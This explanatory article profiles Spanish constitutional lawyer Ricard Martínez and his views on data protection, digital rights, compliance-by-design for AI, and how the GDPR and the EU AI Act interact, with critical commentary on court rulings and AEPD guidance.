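# Ricard Martínez on AI, data protection and digital rights in Spain

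## Who is Ricard Martínez, and what part has he had in Spain's digital-rights law?

Ricard Martínez Martínez is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who works on data protection, the law governing what companies and public authorities may do with information about people. He teaches at the Universitat de València and directs its Chair for Privacy and Digital Transformation, which Microsoft funds. Since about 2019, much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence. He argues that developers can build AI lawfully if they apply the relevant law from the first stage of design, and that regulators should support that work as well as restrain it. He has also sat on two government working groups on "digital rights", the Spanish term for people's rights when they go online, work at a screen or are subject to an algorithm's decision.

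The main law in his field is the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Anyone who uses personal data needs a legal ground for it and must be able to prove compliance. They must collect the data for a stated purpose and take only what that purpose requires. The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, with some exceptions. In Spain an independent agency, the AEPD (Agencia Española de Protección de Datos), interprets and enforces these rules.

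### Career and chair

Martínez came to the subject through practice as much as through scholarship. According to his December 2021 CV on the Universitat de València website, he became the university's data-protection technician in 2002 and had to bring its databases into line with the law. He received his doctorate in constitutional law there in 2004. From 2007 to 2011 he headed the studies area of the AEPD, where he oversaw guides and directed Evalúa, a program organisations could use to check their own compliance. He was then president of APEP, the Spanish association of privacy professionals, until May 2016. He has also served the universities of Valladolid, Burgos, Salamanca and La Laguna as data protection officer, the in-house adviser and monitor that the GDPR provides for. Much of his writing takes the standpoint of that officer, who has to make a project lawful before it starts, and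 this is relevant to a dispute described below.

The CV is five years old, but a July 2024 biography from LSTS (2024), a research group on law, science and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still lists him as professor in Valencia and director of the chair. That is the latest dated confirmation found. The undated page *Director of the Chair*, from the Universitat de València, lists him as a full-time lecturer and adds that the AEPD honoured a health-data project of his in 2021.

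He has directed the chair since 12 December 2016. Company chairs at Valencia are long-term collaboration agreements between the university and a sponsor, according to the Universitat de València's leaflet *MEETUVCÀTEDRES*. In the leaflet, Martínez says the aim is to show the value of privacy in driving digital change that respects fundamental rights. Gabriel López, Microsoft's director of regulatory affairs for Spain and Portugal, says there that the company wanted a space to reflect on the opportunities and risks of rapid technological change. The chair runs seminars, training and public events. In May 2021 it opened CafeterIA, an online series of debates on AI, with a session on prenatal medicine, according to Universitat de València news. Speakers at its 2022 conference on health research included Mar España, then director of the AEPD, and a Microsoft lawyer.

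It is unclear whether Microsoft still funds the chair. The chair's sponsor page at the Universitat de València names Microsoft but is undated, and the 2024 biography still calls it the Microsoft Chair. No renewal agreement or funding amount has been found.

### A constitutional article about computers

Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution of 1978 requires the legislature to limit the use of computing to protect citizens' honour, privacy and full exercise of their rights. In 2000 the Constitutional Court drew from that provision a fundamental right to data protection, distinct from the right to privacy. The right to data protection lets people control their data even when the data are not secret.

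Martínez wrote about this right while he was still a doctoral student, in *Vida privada a la societat de la informació*. He called it the main legal barrier against illicit uses of information technology but spent the last pages on its weaknesses. Control over data rests on consent, yet a user who must consent to get a service has little practical way to refuse. Security exceptions were wide, and the police had little supervision. He also found it absurd that cameras recorded ordinary citizens everywhere without their knowledge while the same body of law seemed to shield the list of properties that politicians acquire in office.

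In *Designing artificial intelligence. Challenges and strategies for achieving regulatory compliance* (2019), Martínez objects that courts and scholars had treated Article 18.4 as a basis for data protection and neglected its other possibilities. He argues that lawyers should read the article in today's historical context and set aside its negative wording. On his reading, the legislator's task is now to regulate the proper use of information technology, which includes limiting it but can often mean promoting it. He thinks the legislator should consider every fundamental right and constitutional principle in doing so, beyond the privacy rights in Article 18.

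The breadth of that reading is easy to accept, since the article already mentions the full exercise of citizens' rights. It is harder to read promotion into the article, because its verb is "limit", and Article 9 already offers a constitutional basis for promoting good uses of technology by telling public authorities to promote the conditions for real freedom and equality. So it is not clear that Martínez's reading would change the outcome of any court case. It would instead require the legislator to treat restraint and encouragement as parts of one job. Not everyone shares his regret about the narrow reading. *De la «libertad informática» a la constitucionalización* (2017), an article in the Revista de Derecho Político, praises the courage with which interpreters derived an autonomous right from a mandate about the dangers of technology.

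### Title X and the rights of workers

Martínez thought parliament had already legislated in the spirit he recommends. The *Ley Orgánica 3/2018, de 5 de diciembre* (the "2018 data-protection law") adapts Spanish law to the GDPR. Its Title X also adds a catalogue of digital rights in areas such as work, the media and the protection of minors.

In a footnote to the 2019 article, Martínez praises the drafting as functional. It avoided a debate over whether to reform the Constitution to include new rights, and it allowed for public policies, for instance on inequality and digital education, alongside guarantees and limits. Rallo Lombarte (2020), in *Una nueva generación de derechos digitales*, gives the new rights a more ambitious purpose, which is to subordinate technology to the individual and preserve human dignity. Martínez had belonged to the first of the two working groups, which the ministry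 then responsible for digital policy set up on citizens' digital rights. His biographies do not credit him with any clause of Title X.

The best-known of the new rights is digital disconnection, in Article 88, which lets workers and public employees disconnect outside working hours to protect their rest, holidays and family life. Martínez goes through the article in a set of slides for universities, *Implicaciones laborales en el ámbito universitario de la nueva normativa*. The employer must first hear the workers' representatives, then write an internal policy that covers managers and people who work from home, sets out how staff can exercise the right, and provides for training to prevent "computer fatigue" (the law's term). The scope of the right depends on collective bargaining and the nature of the job, since some posts involve being on call.

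Critics object to that dependence. Miñarro Yanini (2019), in *La desconexión digital en la práctica negocial*, finds that much more effort went into the form of Article 88 than into its substance. The complaint seems fair, because if the collective agreement does not cover disconnection and the employer's policy is vague, it is hard to say exactly what the employee is entitled to. Martínez does not address the objection in his slides. He heads this part "What to do?" and explains how an employer can comply.

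Articles 89 and 90 are stricter. Employers may use cameras to supervise work, but they must tell staff beforehand, expressly, clearly and concisely. They may not put cameras or microphones in changing rooms, toilets, canteens or similar places. They may record sound only where there are relevant risks to the safety of premises, goods or people. As a rule, they must delete the images within a month. They must also give workers prior notice before tracking their location.

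Martínez reads these articles together with older constitutional case law. In 2000, the Constitutional Court found recording sound disproportionate in the Casino de la Toja case, but in the Ensidesa case it accepted cameras that filmed only the tills and the counter area. The Court had been inconsistent on prior notice. In 2013 it objected to the lack of notice in a case about the Universidad de Sevilla, but in 2016 it accepted a general sign as sufficient in a case about the clothing chain Bershka. Article 89's express duty to give prior notice is therefore a real gain for workers.

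Martínez asks whether employment law is the only possible legal ground for location tracking, and suggests others, such as preventing exposure to dangerous chemicals or responsibility for patients. He then sets out a procedure in which the employer defines the purpose, technology and people concerned, analyses the risks to their rights, and decides whether the case needs an impact assessment, the fuller analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data. The employer builds safeguards into the design, and the unions take part. Article 91 lets collective agreements add further guarantees, and Martínez calls the statutory ones a minimum.

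### Political opinions and the electoral law

A final clause of the same 2018 law, which was much less well received, added Article 58 bis to Spain's electoral law. The article's first paragraph treated parties' collection of data on people's political opinions "in the context of their electoral activities" as being in the public interest, provided that the parties offered "adequate guarantees", which the article did not specify. The clause came soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political targeting, and many people read it as a licence for parties to keep files on citizens' ideology.

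The Socialist group's original amendment had been stricter. It would have required an impact assessment before any propaganda based on systematic voter profiles, and would have banned such propaganda on social networks unless recipients learned who was behind it and how they had been selected. Both provisions were removed as the bill went through parliament.

Martínez responded in the magazine Telos in spring 2019 with *Partidos, algoritmos y campañas electorales*. He concedes that the article lost technical quality in parliament and that one possible reading of it would be unconstitutional, but he rejects the alarm over it. He writes that nobody should presume that parties will act unlawfully, and that the missing guarantees apply anyway because the GDPR fills the gaps in the electoral law. He then reasons as a data protection officer would, arguing that a party that wants to profile people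 by ideology should carry out an impact assessment. The assessment would have to conclude that the party cannot go ahead, because Article 16.2 of the Constitution protects everyone from having to declare their ideology, and an ideological profile drawn up without consent would irreversibly damage that freedom. The AEPD would also refuse if consulted, and a party that broke the rules could be fined.

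If doubts remained, he thought the Constitutional Court might uphold the article by interpreting it narrowly. The Court could hold that the article applied only in the electoral period, that parties could use data from public sources only to foster democratic debate, and that they could never segment individuals by ideological profile. Parties could still gather information to guide their programmes. He also mentioned that the AEPD could issue a circular interpreting the article.

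The AEPD did issue a circular on 7 March 2019, two days after the Defensor del Pueblo (Spain's ombudsman) had challenged the first paragraph before the Court. The government's lawyer defended the paragraph on grounds close to Martínez's, arguing that the guarantees already existed in the GDPR and the 2018 law and that the circular had merely compiled them.

The Court disagreed and, in *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019*, annulled the first paragraph for three defects, each a breach of Article 18.4 read with the rule that only a statute may regulate fundamental rights. Parliament had not identified the purpose of the interference, set its conditions or laid down the guarantees. The judges refused to infer the guarantees from two texts of nearly a hundred articles each, neither of which deals specifically with safeguards for data on political opinions. They noted that the GDPR itself leaves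 it to the legislator to set specific safeguards for sensitive data, and to do so expressly. The circular could not supply the missing guarantees, because the AEPD has power only to set criteria for how it will apply the GDPR and the 2018 law. Letting the agency supply them would have defeated the rule that reserves fundamental rights to statute. The Court could not save the article by interpretation either, because that means choosing between equally reasonable readings of a rule, and most of this rule was missing.

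Martínez and the Court largely agreed on substance, since he too thought ideological profiling unlawful. They differed over where the protection has to be written down, and the Court's position is stronger because a party writes its own impact assessment. His argument shows what a conscientious officer would conclude, but citizens need protection from officers who are not conscientious. The ombudsman had challenged only the first paragraph, so the annulment left the second in place. That paragraph lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources for political activities during the electoral period, so what Martínez wrote about the limits on such use remained relevant. No written reply by him to the ruling has come to light.

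### The Charter of Digital Rights

In June 2020 the government appointed a group of experts to advise on a Charter of Digital Rights that would complete Title X, and promised a public consultation, as the trade site ESMARTCITY (2020) reported. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, a professor of administrative law, coordinated the group. Martínez was one of its five rapporteurs, with Susana de la Sierra, Manuela Battaglini, Borja Adsuara and Moisés Barrio. Twelve other experts took part, along with representatives of two ministries and the AEPD. The government put a draft out for consultation in November 2020 and published the final text in July 2021.

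The Charter is not a reliable statement of Martínez's own views. According to a footnote in the Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021), the members did not agree on every point and the text does not commit any of them individually. The Charter does have one notable overlap with his 2019 article: it declares that "compliance by design", the article's central idea, applies in full to the development of digital environments. No public record shows who added that provision.

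The Charter is fairly detailed on AI. Section XXV calls for systems that centre on human dignity, pursue the common good and do no harm. It rules out discrimination in AI-based decisions and in the use of data, and provides for transparency, auditability, traceability and human oversight. People may request human intervention and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

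The provisions on public administration are more concrete. Citizens should be told which data a system used, its margin of error and whether its output decides the matter. They should get reasons in plain language, including when an official departs from the system's proposal. Discretionary decisions stay with people unless the law provides otherwise. Employers should tell staff representatives about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect hiring or working conditions.

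The Charter binds no one, as the Gobierno de España concedes in the preamble, which says it has no normative character. Its wording also softened between the consultation draft and the final version. In the draft, *Documento para consulta pública Carta Derechos Digitales* (2020), the laws "will" specify how rights work in digital settings and will regulate their effectiveness. In the final version, the authorities will promote measures so that the laws "can" specify how rights work in these settings.

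Defenders have two replies. The first, in the preamble, is that the Charter describes how existing fundamental rights apply in new situations and offers public authorities a frame for action, rather than creating new rights. Much of its content, such as that on data protection, is binding through other laws. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer also at Valencia, gives the second reply in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*. He would first make full use of existing rights, since they already come with guarantees, but he thinks that recognising new ones has symbolic and educational value. He adds that precise definitions and effective means of protection are vital. By that standard, the new parts of the Charter are weak. In its last section the government promises to adopt suitable measures to make the Charter effective, but that promise is not binding either.

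Martínez's view of the objection is unknown. Mobile World Capital's *Experts are committed to protect rights regarding freedom, equality and participation* lists him on a panel that explained the first draft to the public, but no text of his own on the Charter has been found.

The promise has led to some activity. On 30 April 2024 Red.es, a public body under the digital ministry, signed an agreement with six universities, including Valencia, and four other organisations, including the national bar council. According to the *Resolución de 13 de mayo de 2024*, in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, the partners are to use working groups and meetings to develop legislative and non-legislative measures on rights in new digital environments. The passage on Valencia's contribution mentions the law faculty's research group and the university's robotics and ICT institute. Martínez's CV also lists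 him as a researcher at the institute, but the passage names no individual.

No statute, bill or published set of proposals from this agreement has come to light. The later steps on record belong to the wider programme. A separate Red.es agreement, with a group that includes the foundations of Telefónica and "la Caixa", set up a Digital Rights Observation Space, and the BOE's *Resolución de 7 de mayo de 2026* (2026) published an addendum to that agreement. The same month, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced a first national Digital Rights Meeting, at which 44 organisations would help run free workshops on subjects such as algorithmic transparency and privacy. Workshops fit the educational value that Cotino sees in the Charter, but they create no enforceable rights.

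## How does he think AI should be designed to comply with the law?

Martínez proposed compliance by design in 2019, in the same *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic* article that contains his reading of Article 18.4. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so developers had no AI statute to follow at the time. His proposal extends the GDPR's requirement of data protection by design, which means building data-protection safeguards into a system from the planning stage. He argues that developers should build in compliance with all the law that applies to their project in the same way, from the Constitution to sector-specific rules.

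### What he rejects

He mainly criticizes the way internet companies have innovated since about 2000, quoting Mark Zuckerberg's motto, "Move fast and break things". Under this approach, he says, a company with a profitable idea launches it at once, does whatever it takes to win users and treats anything the law does not prohibit as permitted. If it succeeds, it earns enough to pay the fines and compensation, which become another cost of doing business. He is also wary of theories that would give robots their own legal personality, because companies could use them to avoid liability.

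Martínez argues that existing law applies to digital products, and he rejects the excuse that it belongs to an analogue world. In his example, social networks at first let anyone tag anyone in photos, and only later let users block it. He points out that the Constitution and a 1982 law already protected a person's image, although people credit newer data-protection rules for the change. Developers who had studied that law would have included the blocking function in their first test version. The example shows that old law can lead to a specific design feature, though this is easier to see in hindsight, since someone still had to work out that a general right over one's image called for a way to block tags.

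The AEPD takes a similar position on data protection. Lorenzo Cotino (2026), the Valencia lawyer who now heads the agency, said in a talk that data-protection law applies in full whenever an AI system processes personal data, whatever AI-specific rules may follow.

Martínez is just as critical of lawmaking driven by fear. He complains that the EU regulates each technology in turn (computers, the internet, social networks) and is always late. He accepts that specific laws may be reasonable after a while, but thinks a slow and fearful legislator would leave Europe buying technology that others develop. He wants fundamental rights to be a goal of AI development as well as a limit on it, and lists ways AI can help or harm those rights. For instance, data analysis can help lawyers work through the documents in a big corruption case, while a biased system can distort decisions on prison benefits.

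### The GDPR as a model

Martínez uses data-protection law as a model, though he concedes that it is not known for encouraging innovation. He chooses it because the GDPR already contains procedures for finding legal problems before a product exists, namely risk analysis, impact assessments and data protection by design. Many AI developers have to follow these procedures anyway, because their systems need large amounts of personal data.

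He then carries the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR over to AI:

- **Lawfulness.** Developers may not build a system that they know would break the law.
- **Proportionate data.** The amount and type of data must fit the purpose, and the data must come from a legitimate source.
- **Accuracy.** The data must be reliable, because a system can learn to discriminate from its data even if its code is neutral. A customer-service assistant that learns in an environment hostile to immigrants could become xenophobic.
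- **Transparency.** Outsiders must be able to audit the system, so the team has to document how it built it.
- **Security.** This covers the system's technical operation as well as its protection against intruders.

Transparency is the data protection principle that changes most when applied to AI. Under the GDPR, it mainly means telling people what happens to their data, but Martínez also wants someone to be able to inspect the AI system. Documentation can show which data a team used and what choices it made, but it may not explain why a neural network reached a particular result.

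### A lawyer in every phase

Martínez bases the order of work on a software-development cycle that the Norwegian data-protection authority recommended in 2018. It has seven phases: training, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. The team then repeats the cycle so that compliance keeps up with changes to the system.

Staff training comes before any technical work. Developers and managers do not need to be legal experts, but respect for the law and people's rights should guide decisions across the organisation. Specialists in law and ethics join the project at the start.

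Martínez writes most about the requirements phase. In this phase, the lawyer identifies all the law that applies, starting with the rules for the sector where the system will operate, such as healthcare or banking. The team then looks for weaknesses in the project and threats to it, and estimates how likely each is to cause a breach of the law or harm to people.

In the design phase, the lawyer helps the team build the Article 5 principles into the system and document how it did so. During coding, programmers often change their approach, notice new possibilities or make chance findings in the data. A legal analysis from the start can therefore be out of date before the product is finished, so Martínez wants legal support to be permanently available. He also insists that every task must be lawful, so a lawful product does not excuse illegal steps in making it.

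Testing shows whether the system works properly, and at release the lawyer checks that the version customers will get is lawful. Martínez does not suggest how many errors are too many, or how to find out whether they affect one group more than another. The AEPD has since filled part of this gap in a technical note, *Exactitud, idoneidad y calidad de los datos en tratamientos de datos personales* (2026). It requires organisations to measure the quality of a system's results, because otherwise they cannot show that the system achieves its purpose. It adds that a good overall score can hide errors about individuals.

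In the maintenance phase, the lawyer studies the system's results, errors and incidents, proposes improvements and reviews each new version. Martínez expects lawyers to learn how technology projects work and to take part in the practical work.

Compliance costs money, but in *Inteligencia artificial y datos*, an interview published by the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), Martínez says he is not worried about large companies. They already have advisers and compliance units, and can add AI to their data-protection routines. He found that the smaller companies he has met in European projects expected AI to be "plug and play" and did not even comply with data-protection law.

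### Scoring the risk

Martínez reproduces a matrix from the AEPD for measuring risk. The team scores each threat's likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two scores.

| Severity | Unlikely (1) | Low likelihood (2) | Probable (3) | Very likely (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Serious (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Significantly serious (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

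The matrix has four risk levels, from low to very high. The team must then remove the risk or reduce it until it is tolerable.

Martínez does not work through an example, so this one is ours. A company wants to rank job applicants with an AI tool trained on past decisions that favoured men. The team thinks it probable (3) that the tool will rank women too low and considers the harm serious (3), so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9. As a safeguard, the company then bars the use of any new version until tests show that equally qualified men and women get similar rankings. If the tests are reliable enough to make discrimination unlikely (1), the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3. Severity stays at 3 because a woman who loses a job through discrimination suffers the same harm however rare such cases are.

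The labels rank harms, but there is no reason to think that a "probable" harm is exactly three times as likely as an "unlikely" one. Multiplying the scores relies on such ratios, which can determine which harm ranks as worse. A probable harm of low severity scores 3 × 2 = 6, while an unlikely harm of the highest severity scores 1 × 4 = 4. If the same four severity labels were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first harm would still score 6, but the second would score 8.

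Martínez does not discuss this problem, but he limits what the scores can justify. Lawyers cannot demand zero risk, he writes, except where the harm to people's rights would be *inasumible*, or unacceptable. That word is from the Spanish original, *Inteligencia artificial desde el diseño* (2019); the English version has "unaffordable". He also calls fundamental rights an insurmountable barrier for industry and researchers. So a low score cannot excuse an unacceptable violation, and the matrix is best used to decide which problems to tackle first. But he gives no test for the harder judgement of which harms are unacceptable.

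The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) covers AI agents, which use language models to pursue a goal with some autonomy. It sets out a safeguard that needs no scores, the "Rule of 2" from cybersecurity. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things at once: process unchecked input, reach sensitive information and act automatically. An email agent that reads any incoming message, has free access to the user's files and sends replies unsupervised would break the rule, however unlikely an attack seemed. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, and expects a wider analysis of people's rights as well.

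### When a project must stop

Martínez says a serious risk to rights requires the impact assessment in Article 35 of the GDPR, which he describes as an "aggravated" risk analysis. He thinks almost any AI project using personal data will probably need one, and gives marketing profiles, credit scoring and insurance as examples.

The AEPD is a little less demanding about agents. An organisation that starts using one must carry out a new round of risk management and review any existing impact assessment. Whether it needs a new assessment depends on the type of agent and what the agent does with the data.

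Martínez thinks the assessment can lead a team to redesign the product or decide that it is not viable. In his view, a team must drop a project if it knows that the system would break the law, or if the system would cause unacceptable harm to rights that no redesign can prevent. He had used the same reasoning against political parties that wanted to profile voters by ideology.

He also states a stricter rule, that nobody may design a project knowing that it can harm people. Taken literally, this would rule out the hiring tool even at a score of 3, which conflicts with his acceptance of tolerable risk. He probably means that developers must address any harm they foresee, but he does not explain how to reconcile the two statements.

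A more practical weakness is that the company assesses itself, as in his defence of the electoral law. A company that budgets for fines has a motive to understate its risks. Martínez wants AI systems to be auditable, but he does not name an auditor or propose heavier penalties. His method therefore helps developers who want to comply, but does much less about the companies he criticises at the start of the article.

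### Systems without a fixed purpose

The cycle works best when the team knows what the system is for, because the lawyer starts from the law of a particular sector and the purpose determines how much data the team may use. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can summarise a medical record or screen job applicants, so its developer cannot list in advance all the laws its customers will have to follow.

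In 2019 this was a remote problem. General-purpose AI appears in the article mainly as fiction, in a story from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* about a machine that ends up watching over a world government. Martínez did notice that some machine learning searches for correlations without a more specific purpose. Permanent legal support would help there, because the lawyer could examine new uses as they appeared, but it would help less once thousands of customers were finding uses the developer never heard about.

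In the datos.gob.es interview he adds safeguards that do not depend on predicting the purpose. He says organisations should have contingency plans for shutting a system down, restoring an earlier state or handing control to a person when something goes wrong. He also mentions the AI Act's special controls on large models. No text has been found in which he explains how the developer of such a model should carry out the requirements phase.

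The AEPD's answer is to assess each use separately. In its guidance on agents, it points out that an organisation can use the same agent for several purposes, some of which may need an impact assessment while others do not. In its January recommendations on generative AI, the AEPD (2026) likewise applies data-protection principles to each use that involves personal data, and calls for updated assessments when a system changes significantly. On this approach, Martínez's cycle suits the hospital or employer that uses a model for a particular purpose.

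According to the AEPD's technical note, developers can only define the data quality they need once they know what the intended uses require. That condition is hard to meet for a company training a model that people may use for almost anything.

### His charge against the authorities

Martínez defends data-protection law as a model for AI against the objection that it has slowed innovation. He argues that the authorities' approach has held back projects in Spain more than the legislation has. He writes that the AEPD, Spain's data-protection authority, overlooks "with particular and worrying regularity" the reality to which it applies the rules. He knew the agency from working there for four years, but he cites no decision, abandoned project or figure to support the charge.

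In the interview, he said he sees "a very dark future" if regulators impose standards from above that companies and universities lack the capacity to meet. He teaches future AI entrepreneurs, and says they are overwhelmed when they encounter the legal framework because they cannot find affordable support or usable models to follow.

The AEPD's recent guidance is closer to his position than one might expect. *La AEPD vincula la exactitud del RGPD a la finalidad del tratamiento* (Santos, 2026) reports that the agency published a technical note on 21 July 2026. In it, the AEPD argues that the purpose of processing determines how accurate data must be. The accuracy principle requires data to be good enough for the task, while data minimisation prevents an organisation from collecting more data, or more detailed data, than the task requires.

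So some individual entries in a training set may be false. In one of the AEPD's examples, a table is missing several salaries, and the developer fills the gaps for Valencia with 22,250, the average of the two Valencian salaries in the table (36,900 and 7,600). These estimates may be wrong for each person, but the data set can still be good enough for its purpose. The agency is stricter about results that affect a particular person, where truth and up-to-date information matter more.

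In another example, credit scores average 0.65 in one postcode and 0.85 elsewhere, and the developer removes the bias by adding 0.2 to every score in that postcode. Martínez had warned in 2019 that AI could lead to discrimination by postcode, and this is a concrete way to prevent it. But the correction assumes that the whole gap is bias, and a developer would need evidence for that.

The AEPD also warns that excessive demands for data quality can burden developers and, at worst, lead them to abandon business or research projects. This is close to Martínez's complaint. But the agency partly blames legislation for the strict view of accuracy. Spain's 1999 data-protection law required data to reflect a person's current situation truthfully, whatever the purpose. The GDPR ties accuracy to purpose, but the AEPD finds that the older reading often persists out of habit.

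The agency still sets limits. If a data set is not good enough to train the system, developers may access it only as far as necessary to check its quality. In its guidance on agents, the AEPD warns against both "irrational rejection" and uncritical acceptance. It suggests that agents could even improve data protection, for example by hiding details that might bias an official deciding a case. In October 2026 it advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review the agents' memory and history, as Europa Press (2026) reported in *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*.

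None of this refutes Martínez's charge about how the authorities behaved before 2019. Testing that charge would require looking at how they handled actual projects, and he names none. The guidance also only partly addresses his later complaint about support, because the document on agents is 71 pages long and a small company still has to pay someone who can apply it.

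## What does he expect of the EU AI Act, and how does it relate to the GDPR?

When Martínez proposed compliance by design in 2019, a lawyer on an AI project had to piece the rules together from other fields of law. The AI Act is the EU's first general statute on AI itself. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in July 2026, and its last provisions will apply from August 2028.

Martínez explained the Act in the datos.gob.es (2025) interview, a January podcast with him and the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos. He thinks the EU wrote it to avoid a repeat of what happened with social media. In his view, AI companies open their tools to the public to compete for people's data, and users who play with the tools are doing the companies' work.

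### Red lines and product rules

He finds two approaches in the Act. Under the first, the EU will not tolerate AI that endangers democracy or the rule of law, or seriously infringes fundamental rights. The second treats AI as a product. He compares it to a car, which the manufacturer must build according to rules and can sell only once it is safe.

In an undated post for datos.gob.es on why AI is not "plug and play", he goes through eight practices that the Act prohibits. They include manipulating people subliminally, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone and inferring emotions at work or in schools. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth prohibition, which the 2026 amendments added and which took effect this December. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

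Martínez also writes that the EU will not allow any AI that could create systemic risks to democracy. The Act is more permissive. It classes systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, so companies may sell them if the systems meet the conditions. It uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models, which are also allowed on the market, under the Commission's supervision.

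His account of the product rules also needs a correction. He says that researchers can do almost whatever they want, but that a company must classify a system's risk before selling it. If the risk is high, he says, the company must follow a standardised design process, and an outside organisation designated by a member state (a "notified body") must check the system before it gets the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The authorities monitor the product after it goes on sale.

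There are two ways to assess a high-risk system, according to a datos.gob.es (2026) guide to Spain's official AI materials. One involves a notified body. In the other, called internal control, the provider checks its own system. Providers use internal control for most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices.

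This weakens the comparison with cars, which an approval authority must clear before sale. It also leaves a gap in Martínez's own method, in which companies assess themselves and he names no auditor. A notified body could have been that auditor, but it will not normally assess a hiring tool.

The freedom he describes for researchers is also limited, because the AI Act largely exempts research but leaves the GDPR in force. A university that trains a model on personal data still needs a legal basis for doing so.

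### The new timetable

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

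One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a provider who follows official EU standards complies with the matching requirements, so the provider doesn't have to work out alone what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

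No comment by Martínez on the omnibus has come to light.

### One hiring tool, two laws

The Commission gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk system. If a developer sells such a tool to an employer in Spain, the developer is the "provider" under the AI Act and the employer is the "deployer".

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duties | Needs a legal ground if it trains the tool on real people's CVs | Manages risks, checks the training data for bias, documents the system and assesses its conformity |
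| Employer's duties | Needs a legal ground, tells applicants how it uses their data and carries out an impact assessment if the risk to them is likely to be high | Assigns competent staff to oversee the tool, checks that the data it enters are relevant and representative, keeps logs for at least six months and tells applicants about the tool |
| What the assessment examines | The risk that this use of personal data poses to people's rights | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale |
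| Enforcement in Spain | AEPD | Several authorities, under a bill that had not become law by July 2026 |

For the next year, the GDPR will provide most of the protection for applicants, although the AI Act's prohibitions already apply. For example, the employer could not use the tool to read workers' emotions in video calls, except for medical or safety reasons.

The two laws also fill gaps in each other. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. If the tool rejects applicants automatically, the employer must show that this is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the applicant explicitly consented. But if a recruiter reads the tool's ranking and then makes a real decision, Article 22 may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people base on a high-risk system's output, so the applicant can still ask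 for a clear explanation of the part the AI played.

Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión (2024) identify two further links in *RGPD vs. RIA*, a comparison they wrote as interns at the Catalan data-protection authority. The employer must use the developer's documentation in its own GDPR impact assessment. If the employer is a public body, it must also register the tool in a public EU database, with a summary of that assessment. The GDPR does not require anyone to publish an impact assessment.

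Bias testing is more awkward because the developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data under the GDPR, to find out whether the tool puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. The AI Act permits such use only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The omnibus inserted a new Article 4a on the subject, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

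It is less clear who will enforce the Act in Spain. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a draft law of March 2025 would give the job to the AEPD, the General Council of the Judiciary, the Central Electoral Board and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The contents list of GA_P's *Derecho Digital N.o 22* (2026) still listed it as a bill in July 2026. The EU's data-protection authorities had recommended a larger role for themselves, with responsibility for the high-risk systems in Annex III. If the work is split, an employer that uses an AI tool in hiring might have to answer to the AEPD about applicants' data and to AESIA about the tool.

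Martínez discusses the overlap mainly to warn customers. In the "plug and play" post, he points out that a developer may guarantee that a system works under the right conditions but cannot repair the data a customer feeds into it. If the customer is an employer whose records are out of date, or who never complied with the GDPR, he holds the employer responsible for the result. He advises organisations to put their data in order before they buy a system. He would also apply the Act's data-quality rules for high-risk systems to less risky ones as far as possible, although the law does not require it.

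This is sound advice for a buyer, but it slightly understates developers' responsibility. The Act requires them to use data suited to the setting where customers will use the system. An employer's records are not to blame if a hiring tool fails on ordinary Spanish CVs.

The post is a practical guide and does not discuss harder questions, such as what happens if two authorities disagree about the same system. I found no journal article by Martínez from 2025 or 2026 on how the two laws interact.

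### Why Article 4 matters to him

Martínez considers Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, to be key, though he expects most readers to pass over it. The original text, quoted in Cabral (2025), required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that the people operating AI for them had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The training had to suit their knowledge and the setting in which they would use the system. The article has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems at every level of risk.

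Martínez values the reach of the AI Act, which requires everyone from the developer to the company using the system to understand the technology and its consequences. He thinks this spreads a sense of responsibility along the chain. He sums up that responsibility as "do no harm", a principle lawyers have discussed for two thousand years. Torrijos summarised his idea in the podcast by saying that training people protects them.

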